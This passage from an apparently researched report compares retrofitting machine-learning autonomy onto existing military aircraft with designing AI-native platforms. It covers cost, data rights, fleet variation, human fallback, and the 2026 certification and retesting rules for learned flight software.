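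In September 2025 Merlin and GE Aerospace announced a broader product that combines Merlin's software with GE's flight management systems, the computers that guide an aircraft along its route. *AI-powered uncrewed flight under development by GE Aerospace, Merlin* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the companies were still working out the detailed process and timeline for integrating it. GE's Gary Goz said the work would vary among older flight management systems. Engineers have to examine each platform's computing resources and operating system and determine how much automation the customer wants.

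The KC-135 already needs an upgrade to replace cockpit equipment whose parts are becoming hard to obtain, and the companies want to install the software at the same time. If engineers are already opening the console and retesting its electronics, adding autonomy should cost less than it would as a separate project. The companies also hope to install the software on the KC-46 tanker, the P-8 patrol aircraft and the C-130J transport, which all carry GE flight management systems. A shared component can make a retrofit easier to repeat across fleets of any age.

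Merlin is also helping the Air Force develop A-GRA, the government architecture that already connects outside software to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. According to FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*, the architecture lets the Air Force specify which flight-certified software should stay largely unchanged, so that developers can replace other parts without risking the aircraft's certification. Merlin is working on how an aircraft detects faults, recovers from them and adapts its mission.

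### The two designs side by side

The table combines these records with evidence from the trials and experiments. Entries marked "Design argument" are based on reasoning rather than measurement.

| Issue | Retrofit | AI-native design |
|---|---|---|
| Time to field | Taylor: timeline for the KC-135 still undefined in September 2025 | Helsing: production Europa about four years away in September 2025 |
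| Cost | The Kyiv Independent: roughly $70 for one company's drone vision module | GAO: proposed licence of about $300,000 per new XM-30 per year, rejected |
| Choice of sensors | Lockheed Martin: an added infrared pod let the X-62A track a real jet | Yan and colleagues: joint design raised a detector's score from 0.318 to 0.325 in normal simulated conditions |
| Computing power | Taylor: engineers must examine each platform's computers | Design argument: engineers can reserve capacity, but later models may need more |
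| Data and data rights | Zhang and colleagues: A-10C records exist, but staff must extract and clean them | GAO: rights can depend on how the buyer and supplier fund development |
| Variation within a fleet | Aerospace & Defense Technology: models need extending one platform at a time | Air Force Times: the two drone prototypes use different suppliers' autonomy software |
| Retesting after an update | FLYING: certified flight software can stay largely unchanged | General Atomics: 45 days from the YFQ-42A crash to the announcement that flights had resumed with changed software |
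| Human fallback | DARPA: the pilot of the converted F-16 can switch to human control | Janes: an operator supervised the YFQ-44A's first flight |

Entries in the same row often measure different things. The drone module's price covers hardware, while the XM-30 figure is an annual fee for software on a much larger vehicle. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that retrofit costs thousands of times less.

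Some of the rows also affect each other. Suppose a fleet has three combinations of sensor and computer, and the model's developer releases a corrected version every month. Testing each release on each combination takes 36 rounds of tests a year, compared with 12 for a uniform fleet. A new fleet may start out uniform but lose this advantage as later production batches get different parts. An old fleet could gain it if every aircraft received the same new computer.

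### The case for retrofit

Engineers know from decades of flying how a long-serving aircraft behaves in many kinds of weather and what tends to break. If it malfunctions after a conversion, they can check the parts they added first. The aircraft already has trained mechanics, a supply of spares and crews who know how it handles.

Replacing such aircraft is risky. In Breaking Defense, Eaglen and Ferrari consider three US programmes failed attempts to leap ahead: the Army's Future Combat Systems, the Littoral Combat Ship and the Joint Strike Fighter. The last example is debatable, because it became the F-35, which many air forces now fly. Still, a force that waits for a new platform gets no benefit from machine learning in the meantime. Eaglen and Ferrari suggest starting with something simple, such as fitting commercial driver-assistance technology to the Army's existing wheeled vehicles.

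Existing platforms also have the advantage of years of maintenance and mission records. The A-10C's records were awkward to use, but they supported a better forecast. A new aircraft has no failure history at first, so its designers have to estimate failure rates from component tests or similar machines.

A force can add automation gradually when a platform has a crew. Pilots can take over when the software makes a mistake, and their corrections show developers where it needs work. For intelligence analysis, *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that the Air Force favour tools that fit existing ways of working, partly because these need less training, and use the experience to prepare for more disruptive tools.

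A buyer can also abandon a disappointing retrofit and keep the platform. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a model for detecting suicide risk in survey answers because it did not improve enough on existing tools, which the department still had, to justify its cost. If an aircraft cannot fly without its learned software, the buyer cannot abandon the software and keep flying the aircraft.

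However, as automation succeeds, people become less able to serve as a backup. Much of the planned benefit on the KC-135 comes from flying with a smaller crew, which leaves fewer people to notice errors. Those who remain may lose practice. Warren and colleagues advise the Air Force to plan for a similar loss of skill among analysts.

### The case for designing from the start

Engineers designing a new platform can avoid the obstacles that Zhang and colleagues found in the A-10C's databases. They can decide which signals to record, store every record in a usable format and have the data sent to the developers automatically. Before signing the contract, when competition among suppliers gives it the most bargaining power, the buyer can also negotiate the right to use those data and to hire another company for retraining.

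Designers of a new platform can adopt a common data format. Eaglen and Ferrari quote Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, as saying that the US military has more than a thousand data standards and does not enforce them all. An old platform may need a converter for each format, and each converter can introduce errors. A new platform avoids this only if its buyer insists on a shared standard, because the manufacturer might otherwise add another.

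An uncrewed aircraft can carry out tests that would be too dangerous with a pilot on board. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because their failures may cost money without endangering people in the way that failures of crewed systems do. Developers could deliberately fly an uncrewed aircraft in conditions the model was not trained on, provided the area below is clear. Concern for the pilot of a converted F-16 may keep them from running the tests that would reveal the most about brittleness.

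A new platform may also have more years in which to repay the work. If integration costs C dollars for N aircraft with T years of service left, the cost per aircraft per year is

C / (N × T)

A $100 million project to add machine learning to 100 existing aircraft would cost $200,000 per aircraft per year if they retire in five years, and $40,000 if they serve for 25. An air force that plans to retire a fleet soon may therefore have little reason to convert it, even if the software would work well.

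But these advantages depend on the platform arriving and working. The YFQ-42A's crash showed that new flight software can be wrong about a new airframe. Weapons integration testing on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft entered a new phase in February 2026, and Air Force Materiel Command reported in April that an experimental unit had completed an exercise with the aircraft. This is fast progress for a new design, but the aircraft have no service record yet to compare with a tanker's six decades. If a new platform is late, its learned components may also be out of date when it arrives.

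### Certification and retesting rules in 2026

Authorities certify conventional aviation software largely by checking how engineers wrote it, for instance by tracing each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it. Training sets a learned component's behaviour, so its requirements cannot be traced to code in this way. The National Academies warn that reviews of design and code may provide little evidence that such a component is safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the engineering standards body SAE International, analyses why existing standards do not work reliably for AI.

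SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a new standard together since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. It describes the draft as a process standard, meaning one that tells developers which steps to follow and what evidence to keep. Their presentation to US aviation regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026.

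EUROCAE planned a supporting document for mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Developers who use it to train combat agents may therefore have to wait longer for detailed guidance than developers of image classifiers, whether the aircraft is old or new.

In response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in civil aviation (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a general framework, which a second proposal in 2026 was to apply to each area of aviation. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference still described the third issue of its AI guidance as proposed (EASA, 2026).

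In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain for each learned component and to show that the training data represent it. For a retrofit, that domain should include the features of the host aircraft that affect the data, such as the camera's position, the image processing and any delay on the data bus. A component approved on one aircraft would then need new evidence before an operator moved it to another.

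Civil rules do not bind military aircraft, but they can still influence them. Merlin, for example, wants approval from both the US civil aviation regulator and the Air Force. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive governs the ministry's AI projects, but a separate military regulator certifies aircraft.

US military policy separates developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults, from operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests. The Pentagon's test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial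 Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, contains the most specific US requirements on changes. It requires tests in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Whether a weapon is old or new, developers who change it after its first operational test must verify and test it again. They must also run a regression test, which repeats earlier checks to make sure the change has not damaged critical safety features.

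A retrained model can pass a regression test and still fail in new ways, so testers need fresh examples as well as the old ones. GAO cites White House budget office guidance that agencies should test AI on data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble the data in use as closely as possible. For a retrofit, that means recordings from the host platform. The force must own these recordings and be able to withhold some of them from the developer.
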